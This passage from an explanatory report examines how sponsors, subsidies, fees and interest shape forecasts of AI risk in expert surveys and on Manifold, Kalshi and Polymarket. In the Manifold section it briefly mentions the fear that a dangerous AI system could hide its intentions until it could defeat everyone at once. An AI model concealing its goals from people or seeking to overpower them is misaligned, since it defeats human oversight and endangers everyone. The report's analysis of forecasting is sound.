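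The results support Dietterich's objection less than one might expect. The general question in the table includes the assumption he disliked, and its "extremely bad" category covers more than extinction. Both features should have raised the answers, but the question had the lowest mean of the four, at 9%, probably because respondents had to consider the alternatives when dividing 100% among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad. This format would have been a poor choice if AI Impacts had wanted the highest possible number. But Dietterich's refusal is an example of non-response linked to opinion, and if many skeptics did the same, the survey overstates the field's concern.

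Van Erven wanted the question to name a mechanism, but that could easily have backfired, because the version that named loss of control had the highest median. AI Impacts did ask about more urgent problems. It asked 1,345 respondents how much concern 11 scenarios deserved over the next 30 years. Among them, 86% said false information such as deepfakes deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 71% said the same about AI that worsens economic inequality. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with badly set goals came seventh when the team ranked the scenarios by extreme concern. Half of all respondents saw the everyday risks before any mention of extinction. Newspapers led with the 5% figure rather than the concern about misinformation.

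Margaret Mitchell, the chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, criticized AI Impacts for leaving out the main conferences on AI ethics, where researchers study harms such as discrimination. The team had expanded the survey from two venues to six in 2023 and found that researchers from the added venues held similar opinions, but none of those venues specializes in ethics, so this finding doesn't address her criticism. Mitchell had ignored her own invitation and suspected that junior people, who get less email, were more likely to reply. The citation data support her suspicion, but seniority made little difference to the answers. The share giving at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome was 58% overall, 56% among people with more than 10,000 citations, and 48% among those with at least 20 years in their field.

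Grace told Scientific American that researchers' views on existential risk deserved at least one survey, and that a range of worries could add to the case for caution. She said that her colleagues' beliefs were more varied than people assumed, and that she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against AI causing extinction. She later added that money for this kind of work had been easy to find, so there was little reason to please any particular funder. She thought it would be strange to spend $100,000 on reducing non-response bias and then introduce bias to please a funder.

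The payments are good evidence that AI Impacts wanted a representative sample. The ease of raising money is weaker evidence of independence. It means the team didn't need to adjust its results, but also that some donors readily pay to ask AI researchers about extinction. Those donors can affect public debate by funding this survey, even if they never see a draft question.

Grace also came close to testing the effect of sponsorship in 2022, when she sent invitations with different combinations of logos, including those of the University of Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group known for warning about extinction from AI. About 8% or 9% of recipients responded to each combination before reminders. She describes this as an attempt to raise the response rate rather than a careful experiment, and she reports only how many people replied. Comparing the risk estimates from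 each group would show more directly whether a sponsor's name changes the answers.

### Surveys by other organizations

In 2023 the polling firm Generation Lab surveyed 216 computer science professors in a project with the news site Axios and Syracuse University. Grace and colleagues quote its question, which was about where "we will land with AI in the end" and named no specific risk. About 72% of the professors were somewhat or extremely optimistic, and 17% were pessimistic. In AI Impacts' survey that year, 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. The questions and samples differed, but both sponsors found that most respondents were optimistic. AI Impacts became known for pessimism mainly because it also asked how likely the worst outcome was.

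In a 2022 survey of computational linguists, 36% of 327 respondents agreed that decisions by AI systems could plausibly cause a disaster this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. The survey did not cover extinction, and this yes-or-no question did not measure how likely each person thought the disaster was. The result isn't necessarily more reassuring than the 58% of AI Impacts' respondents who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, because someone who believes in a 5% risk could either agree or disagree that it is "plausible."

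The most serious challenge to AI Impacts' results comes from a 2019 survey in which 524 machine learning researchers divided their probability among the same five long-run outcomes. Their median for "extremely bad" was 2%, whereas AI Impacts got 5% in 2016 and 2022. Researchers may have become less worried after 2016 and then more worried by 2022. It seems at least as likely that a different team with a different sample can unintentionally shift the median by a few points. The 2019 survey had a 20% response rate, higher than AI Impacts had in 2022 or 2023.

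More recently, O'Donovan and colleagues ran a survey about 53% larger than AI Impacts' 2023 wave, focusing more on researchers' attitudes than on their predictions. AI Impacts considers its own survey's methods much better, citing the other survey's 4% response rate and apparent exclusion of 20% of completed surveys. AI Impacts isn't a neutral judge, but comparing the response rates is fair, and it shows that a larger sample isn't necessarily more representative.

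### What a sponsor can influence

The sponsor of an unscored survey, or the team it pays, decides whom to invite, how persistently to follow up, what to ask, and which results to present first. In AI Impacts' data, the choice between two questions that should have had nearly the same answer changed the forecast date by 69 years. No difference between groups of respondents was nearly that large. Respondents with undergraduate degrees from Asia expected AI to outperform people at every task only 11 years earlier than everyone else did.

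Respondents had no financial reason to tell a funder what it wanted to hear, because AI Impacts promised to anonymize the results and paid the same $50 whatever they answered. Some of their answers would disappoint a donor worried about AI. 55% said that people's concerns about future AI risks come almost entirely or to a large extent from misunderstanding AI research. When asked what rate of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity, 39% chose faster progress and 35% chose slower.

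Researchers' views on how fast AI should progress may have shifted since then. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favored slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. Some of the increase in support for slowing down could come from the wording, because AI Impacts asked about progress in general and offered five speeds, none of which was a complete stop.

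A flat fee also doesn't reward respondents for thinking hard. Dietterich doubts that most of them analyze the risks carefully, and points out that the survey doesn't ask them to justify their predictions. They spend about 15 minutes on questions that range from laundry-folding robots to human extinction. A sponsor could pay for longer answers with written reasons, as the Forecasting Research Institute does, but the same budget would cover far fewer people.

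## Manifold's markets on human extinction

Respondents to the AI Impacts survey received $50 whether or not their forecasts turn out to be correct. On Manifold, a prediction market, people win play money for correct forecasts, and anyone can write a question. Users have repeatedly asked whether AI will kill everyone, but no market can reward a correct "yes" because nobody would be alive to receive the winnings.

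Austin Chen and the brothers James and Stephen Grugett founded Manifold in December 2021. The site gives each new user 1,000 mana, its currency, and sells more, but nobody can exchange mana for cash. The person who writes a question also decides the answer, and moderators overrule them only in exceptional cases. Writing a question costs mana, and the whole fee subsidizes traders. The writer is therefore usually the question's sponsor, and the company warns that anyone who pays a subsidy should expect to lose mana.

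### The grants behind the site

In February 2022 the founders received $200,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund run by effective altruists, to spend four months building the site. Open Philanthropy supplied about 45% of that fund's money in 2022, so Metaculus's best-documented funder also indirectly supported a competitor. According to *April 2023*, a report on the fund's grants (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), Linchuan Zhang, who assessed the application, wanted three strong engineers to work on effective altruist projects and thought the movement lacked good software teams. Those reasons were enough to justify the grant, regardless of how useful play-money forecasts proved to be.

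The FTX Future Fund, the charitable fund of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, then offered to invest $250,000, and another $750,000 if Manifold raised as much elsewhere. It also gave $500,000 for a program that let users turn mana into charitable donations, according to Manifold's tally of gifts to its nonprofit arm. The tally also includes $1.5 million from an anonymous donor for Manifold to give out as grants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2023-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2023) lists $1,241,000 for Manifold's general support, in a round financed by Jaan Tallinn and the Future of Life Institute, but says some of the listed grants might fall through.

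Several of these funders worry about AI risk, but none of the grants paid for a particular question. The funders probably influenced the subject matter more through the site's users, many of whom come from the same circles. Manifold also has a commercial reason to host questions about AI. In March 2025 Stephen Grugett, the chief executive, told investors that the company had dropped its cash-prize sweepstakes, was down to three people, and planned to become the leading site for forecasting and discussing AI. He said it would look for new users in technology and finance.

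### What a subsidy buys

The standard model of a subsidized market comes from the economist Robin Hanson. Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, proposed an automated market maker, a program that always offers to buy or sell at a price set by a formula. Traders buy shares that each pay $1 if a particular outcome happens. If qᵢ is the number of shares sold on outcome i, the program calculates

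C(q) = b ln(Σ exp(qᵢ/b))

and charges each trader the amount by which their purchase raises C. The sponsor chooses b, which sets the size of the subsidy. With a larger b, traders have to buy more shares to move the price by the same amount. The price of outcome i is

pᵢ = exp(qᵢ/b) / Σ exp(qⱼ/b)

Taking logarithms gives b ln pᵢ = qᵢ − C(q). A trader who moves the price from pᵢ to rᵢ receives the added shares and pays the rise in C, so if outcome i happens, their profit is b ln(rᵢ/pᵢ). Someone who knows the true probabilities tᵢ does best by moving the prices all the way to them, and can then expect to earn

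b Σ tᵢ ln(tᵢ/pᵢ)

The sum is the relative entropy between the truth and the price, which measures how wrong the price was. *LMSR subsidy parameter is the price of information* explains that the sponsor is in effect buying information at b per unit. The sponsor should choose b according to how important the question is.

The table applies the formula to two prices that need correcting, with b set at $1,000.

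| | Price 50%, truth 60% | Price 2%, truth 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Trader's stake | $223 | $693 |
| Profit if the bet wins | $182 | $10 |
| Trader's expected profit | $20 | $3 |
| Sponsor's maximum expected cost | $693 | $98 |
| Sponsor's largest possible loss | $693 | $3,912 |

The trader who corrects the rare-event price earns less than a sixth as much and must stake three times as much money. They may also need to do more research, since telling a 1% risk from a 2% risk is hard. A sponsor who sets the same b for every question will therefore get less forecasting work on rare catastrophes.

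Raising b to about $6,450 on the rare event would bring the trader's expected profit back to $20. By Hanson's calculation, the sponsor's expected cost is at most b times the entropy of the starting price. That entropy is low at a price of 2%, so the expected cost would be at most about $630. But the sponsor would have to be able to cover a loss of about $25,000 if the event happened, and the trader would have to stake about $4,500 for an expected profit of $20.

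Manifold uses a different formula. It fills a pool with equal numbers of YES and NO shares. In Manifold's early description, a subsidy of 100 mana provides 100 of each. A Manifold user called Eliza gives the rule for yes-or-no questions in *Manifold should do anything other than throwing away excess shares* (2025). If the pool holds y YES shares and n NO shares, every trade must leave yᵖn¹⁻ᵖ unchanged, where p depends on the starting probability. In a pool of 1,000 mana, ignoring fees, the two corrections in the table would earn about 20 and 4 mana, so researching rare events earns little here too.

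Eliza complained about multiple-choice questions, where p was fixed at one half. In Eliza's example, a user adds 1,000 mana to a question whose leading answer stands at 80%, but the pool gains only 377 mana in value and the rest is lost. Anyone who wanted to support a neglected multiple-choice question about AI could lose most of the mana they added before any trader benefited.

### Why a correct bet on extinction cannot pay

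Suppose a YES share in human extinction by 2100 costs 0.02 mana. The share pays nothing if humanity survives, and if humanity dies out, its owner won't be alive to collect the 1 mana it pays. A trader who cares only about profit should therefore sell YES at any price above zero, even if they put the risk at 50%. A NO share bought for 0.98 mana earns 0.02 mana in every future where its owner is alive to spend it. If everyone traded only for profit and ignored the interest lost while waiting, the price of YES would fall to about zero whatever the true risk was.

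A trader who buys YES at 2% can still profit by selling at 5% if other users become more worried about extinction. But that is a bet on other users' opinions, and whoever holds YES when humanity goes extinct can't collect. Traders on Manifold's *Will humanity go extinct* found an exception. The rules count only biological humans, so if everyone had been uploaded to computers, YES would win and the uploads could collect.

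Manifold's *Guidance for running a market* gives "Will all humans die by AI" as its example of an unresolvable question. The company rewards popularity by adding 20 mana in liquidity for each of a question's first 50 traders and paying the author 5 mana for each. Moderators may end these bonuses for an unresolvable question and exclude it from the site's competitive leagues, although they can keep the bonuses if the question seems valuable.

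Extinction prices nevertheless stay well above zero, because some users buy YES to express a belief and accept the loss. In mid-2023, a market on whether AI would wipe out humanity before 2030 stood at about 25%, and one user held many YES shares. The superforecasters in the existential risk tournament had put the risk of extinction from AI by 2030 at one in a million. A trader who agreed with them still had little reason to bet NO, since doing so at that price would have earned only about 4.5% a year.

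A reader of Ihor Kendiukhov's *AI Doom Markets*, a post listing questions of this kind, pointed out that many of them amount to "mana-weighted polls." A person's influence on Manifold depends on how much mana they have and are willing to lose. Under Hanson's formula, with b at 1,000 mana, one user could raise a market's probability from 2% to 25% for about 270 mana, roughly a quarter of what every new member gets for free. Good forecasters gain influence by accumulating mana, but other people can buy mana.

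### Loans, advance payments and substitute questions

Manifold lends users mana against their open bets. Its free loans carry no interest, and users can claim more each day until they have borrowed as much as they invested. Someone betting against extinction by 2100 can therefore use much of the same mana elsewhere while they wait. For someone betting on extinction, a loan resembles an early payout, because nobody would be left to collect the debt if they were right. But a free loan can't exceed the original stake, so at best they get their own mana back, and they lose it if humanity survives. Loans therefore push the price toward zero regardless of the risk, and what remains above zero measures how much mana believers will give up to make their point. Loans are unavailable on questions that moderators have excluded from the leagues or that have ten or fewer traders.

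In a bet paid in advance, the skeptic gives the believer X to spend now, and the believer repays a larger sum R if humanity still exists on an agreed date. Ignoring interest, a believer who puts the risk of extinction at r expects to gain if X is more than (1 − r)R. An offer of $100 now for $200 in ten years would appeal to anyone who puts the risk above 50%. At 4% interest, however, $200 in ten years is worth only about $135 today, which lowers the break-even risk to 26%.

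The terms of such a bet therefore depend on interest rates and the skeptic's trust that the believer will repay, as well as on the risk of extinction. When that risk is small, the other factors matter more. A 1% risk over ten years changes the fair repayment by about 1%, as much as raising the annual interest rate by 0.1 percentage points. Advance payment would work especially badly in mana, because the believer could spend it only on more bets and questions before the world ended.

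Smaller disasters would leave survivors who could collect their winnings. Prices on Manifold's *Before what year will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause at least 1 million deaths* imply a 78% chance of such a disaster by 2100. A disaster counts only if the AI's behavior surprises its operators, which excludes any disaster they knew they were risking.

To estimate the risk of extinction from that price, a reader has to assume how often small disasters become large ones. Suppose the chance of a million deaths is 10%. Killing all 8 billion people would mean 8,000 times as many deaths. If the probability is inversely proportional to the square root of the death toll, the chance of extinction is about 0.1%, but if it is inversely proportional to the death toll itself, the chance is about 0.001%. Many people who fear AI would reject both assumptions because they expect a dangerous system to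 hide its intentions until it could defeat everyone at once, in which case there might be no million-death disaster beforehand.

Other questions pay out based on what experts later say. Manifold's *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI* depends on the median answer in the next AI Impacts survey, and in May 2026 traders gave a 69% chance that the median would exceed 5%. It was exactly 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, so traders are largely betting on whether the middle respondent will move off that round number. Like the tournament's rewards for predicting other people's forecasts, the market's payouts reward knowledge of opinions. Any non-response bias in the survey would also affect the market's result.

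Manifold's *If humanity survives to 2100* is a market on how high a risk from AI people should have assumed in 2023, and its price stands at 38%. It will be settled much later, in 2100, when the author plans to poll philosophers, superforecasters, AI professionals and any superintelligences. One trader asked what would happen if the author was dead by then. The respondents will also know that humanity survived, which could make the earlier danger look smaller than it was.

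Kendiukhov tried a shorter-term question, on whether Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about AI, will claim to be more than 50% sure that AI will kill everyone within a year. A winning bet could pay out before extinction, though the winner might have little time to use the winnings. The price measures how likely Yudkowsky is to make that claim, which could differ a good deal from the risk of extinction.

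### Questions nobody ordered

Because anyone can write a question on Manifold, it has some that a foundation or an AI company would be unlikely to commission. One, *If AI wipes out humanity*, is about which organization would be responsible. Anthropic leads at 55%, followed by OpenAI at 48%. Under the main rule, only one organization can be responsible, so the probabilities should add up to roughly 100%, but the 13 answers add up to more than 350%. Another question on Kendiukhov's list is whether an AI that had wiped out humanity would resolve the relevant markets correctly.

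Manifold's *If humanity is still alive in 2035, what will be the reason* avoids the payout problem by cancelling all bets if humanity is extinct. Traders can win by correctly predicting why humanity survives, which gives them a reason to think about which safeguards might work, but the market's prices don't show how likely humanity is to survive.

Few people trade on most of these questions, as the following examples show.

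| Subject | Traders | Liquidity, in mana | Mana traded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next survey's median for an extremely bad outcome | 49 | 1,000 | 3,300 |
| Experts' verdict in 2100 on the risk as of 2023 | 17 | 1,000 | 388 |
| Organization responsible for extinction | 9 | 325 | 496 |
| Date of a million deaths from rogue AI | 8 | 1,000 | 338 |
| Extinction by 2100 under eight different conditions | 2 | 4,000 | 230 |

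The question with the most liquidity attracted the fewest traders. Five examples are too few to show that subsidies don't work, and the most popular question has the obvious advantage of closing in 2027, while the others run until 2100.

The two traders on Manifold's *Conditional on the following events*, a market on whether AI will leave fewer than 5,000 people alive, set prices that are barely consistent. They put the risk at 13% if revenue from deep learning, the technique behind modern AI, doubles every two years until 2030, and at 5% if it doesn't, so the overall risk can't be above 13%. They also put it at 45% if somebody shuts down an AI system before 2050 for seeking power, and at 13% if nobody does, so the overall risk can't be below 13%. Both pairs can be right only if revenue is practically certain to keep doubling and such a shutdown is practically certain not to happen.

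The existential risk tournament also used the threshold of 5,000 people, so even a question without a sponsor may take its definition from foundation-funded research. On Metaculus, lbiii (2024) asks about the same risk without conditions in *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000*, and 76 forecasters have given a combined estimate of 2%. Answering on Metaculus takes only time, so forecasters who think the risk is high can say so without staking anything.

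Letting users write their own questions has worked better when traders could collect their winnings quickly. In May 2023 a Manifold user asked whether another well-known statement on AI risk would appear by the end of the month. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, was collecting signatures for one, and people who knew about it bought YES. The center feared a leak and asked the user to delete the question, but Manifold told the user it had no policy of deleting questions for that reason. Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts survey and had signed the statement, stayed up refreshing the web page and bet as soon as the statement appeared. By then, several outsiders had worked out from the trading that a statement was coming.

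## Kalshi and Polymarket: AI questions that attract bettors

Kalshi and Polymarket run prediction markets for real money, and their own employees choose the questions. Kalshi is an American exchange regulated by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal derivatives regulator. Polymarket built its business outside the United States and opened an American exchange in May 2026, starting with sports, according to Sacra's investment report *Polymarket at $375M/year*. Both companies charge bettors a fee to trade, so they can offer AI questions without foundation funding as long as people want to bet on them.

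### Why fast questions pay

Kalshi's *Fees* explains that the company charges for each transaction in proportion to a contract's expected earnings. For C contracts at a price of P dollars, the general fee that Kalshi reported to its regulator in 2022 was

0.07 × C × P × (1 − P)

rounded up to the next cent. River Markets, a company that serves traders, gives the same formula for 2026. The fee peaks at 1.75 cents per contract when the price is 50 cents. At 2 cents, a plausible price for a catastrophe, it is about 0.14 cents.

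The time to settlement affects Kalshi's fee revenue even more. Someone who spends $1,000 on contracts at 50 cents pays a fee of $35. If the contracts settle within a week and the bettor repeats the purchase every week, Kalshi collects $1,820 in a year. Someone who spends $1,000 on No contracts at 98 cents, betting against a catastrophe in the next ten years, pays a fee of about $1.40 and may not trade again for a decade.

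Polymarket charged traders nothing until January 2026. It now uses a similar formula, with a rate that depends on the subject, and charges only takers, the traders who accept an offer that another trader, the maker, has already posted. On November 20, 2026, it raised the rate for technology, the category that includes AI, from 0.04 to 0.05. Questions about geopolitics remain free. The rate is also 0.05 for bitcoin contracts that settle every five minutes (up to 288 times a day) or every fifteen, compared with 0.01 for other cryptocurrency contracts.

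Sacra estimates that in May 2026 Kalshi's annualized revenue was $2 billion, about 1.2% of the money traded there, and Polymarket's was $375 million, about 0.3%. Adding questions seems easy. ACDC's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026) shows that Polymarket opened about 58 times as many science markets in 2025 as in 2024, and about 100 times as many on cryptocurrency.

Exchanges that settle so many contracts also need answers they can check quickly. In Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, Scott Alexander describes a Polymarket question on whether Iran's supreme leader would lose power. The question also covered his being "prevented from fulfilling his duties," and Alexander wonders whether getting stuck in an elevator and missing a meeting would count. With thousands of markets settling every month, some are bound to depend on a case like that. At Kalshi, a staff member decides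 the outcome, and can check a football score far faster than they can determine AI's role in a disaster.

Polymarket also pays traders who keep offers open for others to accept, and it sets the amount separately for each market. These payments serve the same purpose as a foundation's subsidy, but the company chooses which questions get them.

### Sorting 194,000 markets

Dan Schwarz tried to measure how much of this betting could be useful to anyone else. Schwarz previously worked at Google and Metaculus and now runs FutureSearch, which sells AI forecasting and research. For the 2026 essay in Asterisk, Schwarz collected Kalshi and Polymarket markets from January 2024 to early March 2026, plus some older Kalshi markets.

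The collection held about 194,000 markets. Schwarz first removed categories that never seemed useful, such as sports, cryptocurrency prices, celebrities and the weather, which left 13,500 markets. FutureSearch's AI tools then sorted these by the kind of benefit they might offer the public. Only 6,797 markets, or 3.5% of the original collection, passed both steps.

Most of the money was in the categories Schwarz removed. Sports made up roughly 90% of trading on Kalshi. On Polymarket, sports, cryptocurrency prices and elections together made up more than 80%. The potentially useful markets divide as follows.

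| Possible benefit | Markets | Money traded | Where much of it went |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring known risks | 2,821 | $3.8 billion | Geopolitical conflict |
| Predicting government policy | 1,710 | $1.42 billion | A US government shutdown, the next Federal Reserve chair |
| Interpreting news | 1,647 | $1.25 billion | US interest rates |
| Checking leaders' claims | 184 | $173 million | The Epstein files |
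| Producing new information about AI | Dozens | $25 million | Which lab will have the top model |

The $25 million traded on AI is less than 0.4% of the total for the other four rows. A single question, on whether Judy Shelton would be nominated to chair the Federal Reserve, drew $238 million.

Another analyst would sort some of these markets differently. An insurer, for example, might consider weather markets useful. Schwarz also sells AI forecasts, and so has a commercial interest in the essay's conclusion that people will soon prefer to ask an AI model about the future. That interest doesn't affect the trading totals, but whether a market is useful to decision-makers is partly a matter of judgment.

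The chief executives of both exchanges promote their markets as unusually accurate, and Kalshi's chief executive links accuracy to liquidity. Schwarz found that heavier trading went with greater accuracy among markets that lasted at least 90 days, about a quarter of the sample, but found no statistically significant relationship among shorter markets. The result for longer markets doesn't prove that more money made the forecasts more accurate, since bettors may prefer subjects on which good information is already available.

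The growth of the exchanges hasn't helped the useful markets much either. Monthly trading on these markets peaked at $534 million around the 2024 election and was about $466 million by early 2026. Total trading on the median market fell from $81,000 to $42,000 over the same period, and accuracy stopped improving in early 2025.

Schwarz could not compare the exchanges with Metaculus or Manifold because too few of their questions overlapped. In an interview with Collier in *Behind the scenes*, Schwarz guessed that Metaculus was more accurate after adjusting for the difficulty of its questions, but could not prove it. AI questions are among the hardest, and Schwarz said that even the best forecasts about AI are not much better than chance. An inaccurate price on an AI contract may therefore have little to do with how the exchange earns its money.

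Soon after its launch in July 2021, Kalshi offered weekly contracts on COVID-19 cases and vaccinations, the kind of regular questions experts had asked for. The contracts were numerical and settled quickly, but they drew an average of only $8,000 each. A week before the Omicron variant hit, traders gave a 3% chance that German cases would pass 35,000 in the last week of December. Cases did pass that level, though one surprise doesn't show that 3% was unreasonable. The more serious failure was that no hospital system or health agency ever adopted the forecasts, as far as Schwarz could find.

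Schwarz nevertheless told Collier that the exchanges could easily improve by writing better questions, because some interesting ones already attract heavy trading. If he is right, the exchanges could offer good questions about AI under their current business model and just haven't put in the effort. The COVID contracts give some reason to doubt this, because bettors ignored them in the middle of a pandemic, and questions about AI safety thresholds would probably interest fewer people.

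### The best AI of the week

Kalshi's "Best AIs this week?" contracts suit a betting exchange well because the competitors are famous, a new contract can open every week, and the website Arena publishes the result. Visitors to Arena compare answers from two AI models and vote for the one they prefer. Arena converts the votes into scores that work much like chess ratings.

A small lead is enough to win. On the standard chess scale, the stronger side's expected share of wins is

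1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where d is its lead in points. With a lead of 10 points, voters would prefer the top model about 51.4% of the time. The contract would still pay its backers in full, just as it would if voters had preferred the model 90% of the time.

Bettors therefore have to predict how the public will vote and, above all, whether a company will release a new model before the deadline. These predictions tell little to a business choosing an AI supplier for the next two years. Schwarz objects both to the short horizon and to Arena, which AI experts don't regard as a credible measure because it counts votes instead of testing models on tasks. The ranking also leaves out what someone worried about AI would most want to know, such as whether a model has become much better at helping with a cyberattack.

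Other popular AI questions are about money. On Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?*, traders had staked $319,365 by early November 2026 and gave a value between $1.5 trillion and $1.75 trillion a 65.5% chance. Another Polymarket question, about when the AI bubble will burst, has a trading volume of $2.9 million, according to the trading site Accrue. For the bubble to count as burst, three setbacks from a list must occur within 90 days. The list includes the acquisition of OpenAI and a 50% fall in the share price of a major chip supplier.

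Kalshi also has contracts on the price of computing power, which AI companies could in principle use to insure against rising costs. The research firm Allium found that a contract's price was typically still about 10% away from its final value two days before closing, and concluded that the contracts were not ready for serious use as insurance (Fortune, 2026).

### The missing catastrophe contract

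Neither exchange appears to have a contract on a catastrophe caused by AI, such as an attack or accident that kills many people. The nearest substitute is Kalshi's contract on the "Citrini scenario." In early 2026, the financial research firm Citrini Research imagined a scenario in which AI agents replace so many office workers that falling wages and spending set off a mortgage crisis and a stock market crash.

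Solflare's *Will the Citrini scenario happen?* reproduces the rules. The contract pays out if at least three of these things happen before July 2028:

- US unemployment exceeds 10%.
- The S&P 500 stock index falls more than 30% from its level when the contract opened.
- House prices fall more than 10% in a year in any of six large cities.
- Labor's share of national income falls below 50%.
- Consumer prices are lower than a year earlier.

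None of the conditions mentions AI. The financial crisis of 2008 and 2009 would have met three of them, because share prices fell by more than half, house prices in Los Angeles and Phoenix collapsed, and consumer prices in mid-2009 were lower than a year before. A war or a banking panic could do the same by 2028. The price is a forecast of a severe economic crisis from any cause, so it doesn't measure how much of that risk traders attribute to AI.

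According to Kalshi, the price rose from about 10% to more than 30% within weeks, and traders exchanged more than $14 million. An automated analysis by Octagon AI counts only about 47,000 contracts, worth at most $47,000, though it may cover a different period. Oddpool, a guide for traders, reports that the contract carries no fee. If that is right, Kalshi earns nothing directly from these trades, and fees can't be the only reason an exchange hosts a question. Kalshi did get publicity, including an article on its own news site with the latest odds below it.

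An earlier Kalshi contract was more closely related to AI safety. It pays out if OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind or xAI pauses any AI research, training or development for safety reasons before 2027, as verified by The New York Times. The saved copy in Longterm Wiki's *Kalshi AI Research Pause Market* shows traders exchanged only $27,258 in the contract's first 14 months. One user found the question strange, since companies routinely delay models over safety concerns. The rules don't specify how long a delay must last, so the result could depend on whether a reporter calls a delay a "pause".

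Polymarket had a question with a much shorter horizon, which was whether Anthropic would pause AI training by the end of October 2026. On October 10 its traders put the chance at 40%. Polymarket posted the figure on social media, and 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026) told investors it was too high to ignore. The article focused mainly on lost sales of chips and electricity, although a long pause might also matter a good deal for safety.

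Lack of interest from bettors can't fully explain the missing catastrophe contract, because people will evidently bet on mass death if an exchange lets them. 404 Media's *Polymarket Pulls Bet on Nuclear Detonation in 2026* reports that a question on when a nuclear weapon would detonate drew close to $1 million within hours. Polymarket then removed the question and its record from the site.

Regulation and public opinion both discourage such questions. Cohen (2026) explains in *Polymarket removes contract allowing wagers on fate of Cornell students* that the CFTC bans trading related to activity that is illegal under federal or state law. That would probably rule out an American contract on an AI-assisted terrorist attack or cyberattack. Cohen's story covers a contract on Polymarket's international platform about whether prosecutors would charge any of seven men accused of sexually assaulting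 or exploiting a student. The contract drew more than $450,000 before Polymarket removed it in response to public anger. Critics had singled out the celebrities who advertise the company, which also has partnerships with several sports leagues. An exchange that depends on those partners has a commercial reason to avoid questions about mass death, even legal and popular ones.

### The cost of tying up money

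Betting against an unlikely catastrophe means giving up years of interest, so the price can be wrong by a calculable amount before anyone has a reason to correct it. Suppose an exchange offered a contract on an AI catastrophe within ten years, and a well-informed trader knew the true chance was 2%.

If Y is the price of Yes, a No contract costs 1 − Y and pays an average of 98 cents. Ignoring fees, the bet and a savings account that pays 4% are equally good when

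(1 − Y) × 1.04¹⁰ = 0.98

At 4% a year, $1 grows to about $1.48 in ten years, so a No share with a 98% chance of paying $1 is worth about 66 cents today, which puts Yes at about 34%. If Yes trades below that, a trader who cares only about average returns has no reason to bet No, even though the true chance of Yes is 2%.

Betting on Yes has the same problem. A Yes contract will be worth an average of 2 cents in ten years, or about 1.4 cents today. Someone who knows the right probability therefore can't profit from trading while the price is between 1.4% and 34%. Enthusiasts can move the price within that range, and nobody with better information has a financial reason to move it back.

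The range shrinks quickly on shorter questions. The table keeps the true chance at 2% and changes only the time until settlement.

| Time until settlement | Yes price below which betting No doesn't pay |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 3.0% |
| 1 year | 5.8% |
| 5 years | 19.5% |
| 10 years | 33.8% |
| 25 years | 63.2% |

These figures assume that the trader holds the contract until it resolves. Someone who expects others to come to the same view within a year can accept a higher price for No and sell early, though there may be few buyers then.

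Waiting costs don't explain every high price. When the Citrini contract stood at 30%, it had a little over two years to run. A trader who believed the true chance was still 10% could have paid 70 cents for a No contract with an expected payout of 90 cents, a return of about 11% a year. That is well above any savings rate, so either many traders thought a crisis was likely, or some of them wanted insurance, which can push the price of a contract on an economic disaster above traders' own estimate of the risk. People who expect to lose their job or savings in a crash may pay 30 cents for a contract they think has a 20% chance of paying out, because the dollar would arrive when they most needed it.

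### Paying traders to wait

An exchange can largely solve this problem by paying interest on open bets. In December 2026, Kalshi was paying 3.5% a year on cash and open positions. It did not restrict interest by subject, so its AI contracts qualified. To earn interest, users had to live in the United States or its territories and keep an average balance of at least $250.

In the ten-year example, interest at that rate would lower the break-even Yes price from 34% to about 8%. At that price, a No contract costs 92 cents. It would earn about 38 cents in interest over the decade and pay an average of 98 cents at the end. The total is $1.36, which is what 92 cents would grow to in savings at 4%. If Kalshi paid the full 4%, the break-even price would be 2%, the same as the true chance. But Kalshi can change its rate at any time, so a trader can't count on ten years of interest.

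Kalshi pays more to customers it is more eager to attract. It offers 7% on qualifying perpetual futures, which are bets with no end date on the price of assets such as bitcoin and gold. The offer ends once Kalshi has paid out $7 million.

Polymarket pays a higher rate than Kalshi's standard one, but only on questions it selects. In March 2026 it offered 4% a year on 13 political events, including the 2028 presidential election, the 2026 midterms and whether Vladimir Putin would leave office before 2027. None was about AI. Polymarket funded the payments from its own treasury and said they were meant to keep long-term prices accurate. It evidently understood the problem and chose to fix it for political questions that were already popular with bettors.

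Polymarket pays people to hold certain contracts, and this alone can make those contracts differ in accuracy from others with the same horizon. This is one of the clearer effects of funding on forecasts, though it was probably modest in practice because most of the events these contracts covered were less than a year away.

A foundation could pay for interest on bets about AI too. Interest of 4% on $1 million of open bets would cost $40,000 a year, or $400,000 over ten years, which is less than Open Philanthropy's $532,400 award for tournaments between bots and people. The foundation would first have to persuade an exchange to host the question. Interest wouldn't help with questions about human extinction, because people who bet on extinction could never collect.

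### Bettors who already know the answer

Employees of an AI company may know when its next model will come out, which is most of what a bettor needs to know for a "best AI" contract. In 2026 OpenAI fired an employee for trading on prediction markets. Schwarz cites the case in an essay as one of many alleged examples of insider trading, and warns that markets that seem to produce new information often just make private information public.

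Insiders can make prices more accurate. Suppose outsiders give a company a 30% chance of topping the ranking on Friday, but one of its engineers knows that a strong model will come out on Wednesday and puts the chance at 80%. The engineer can buy Yes at 30 cents and keep buying until the price approaches 80 cents. Everyone who looks at the price then gets a better forecast, and the people who sold to the engineer pay for it through their losses.

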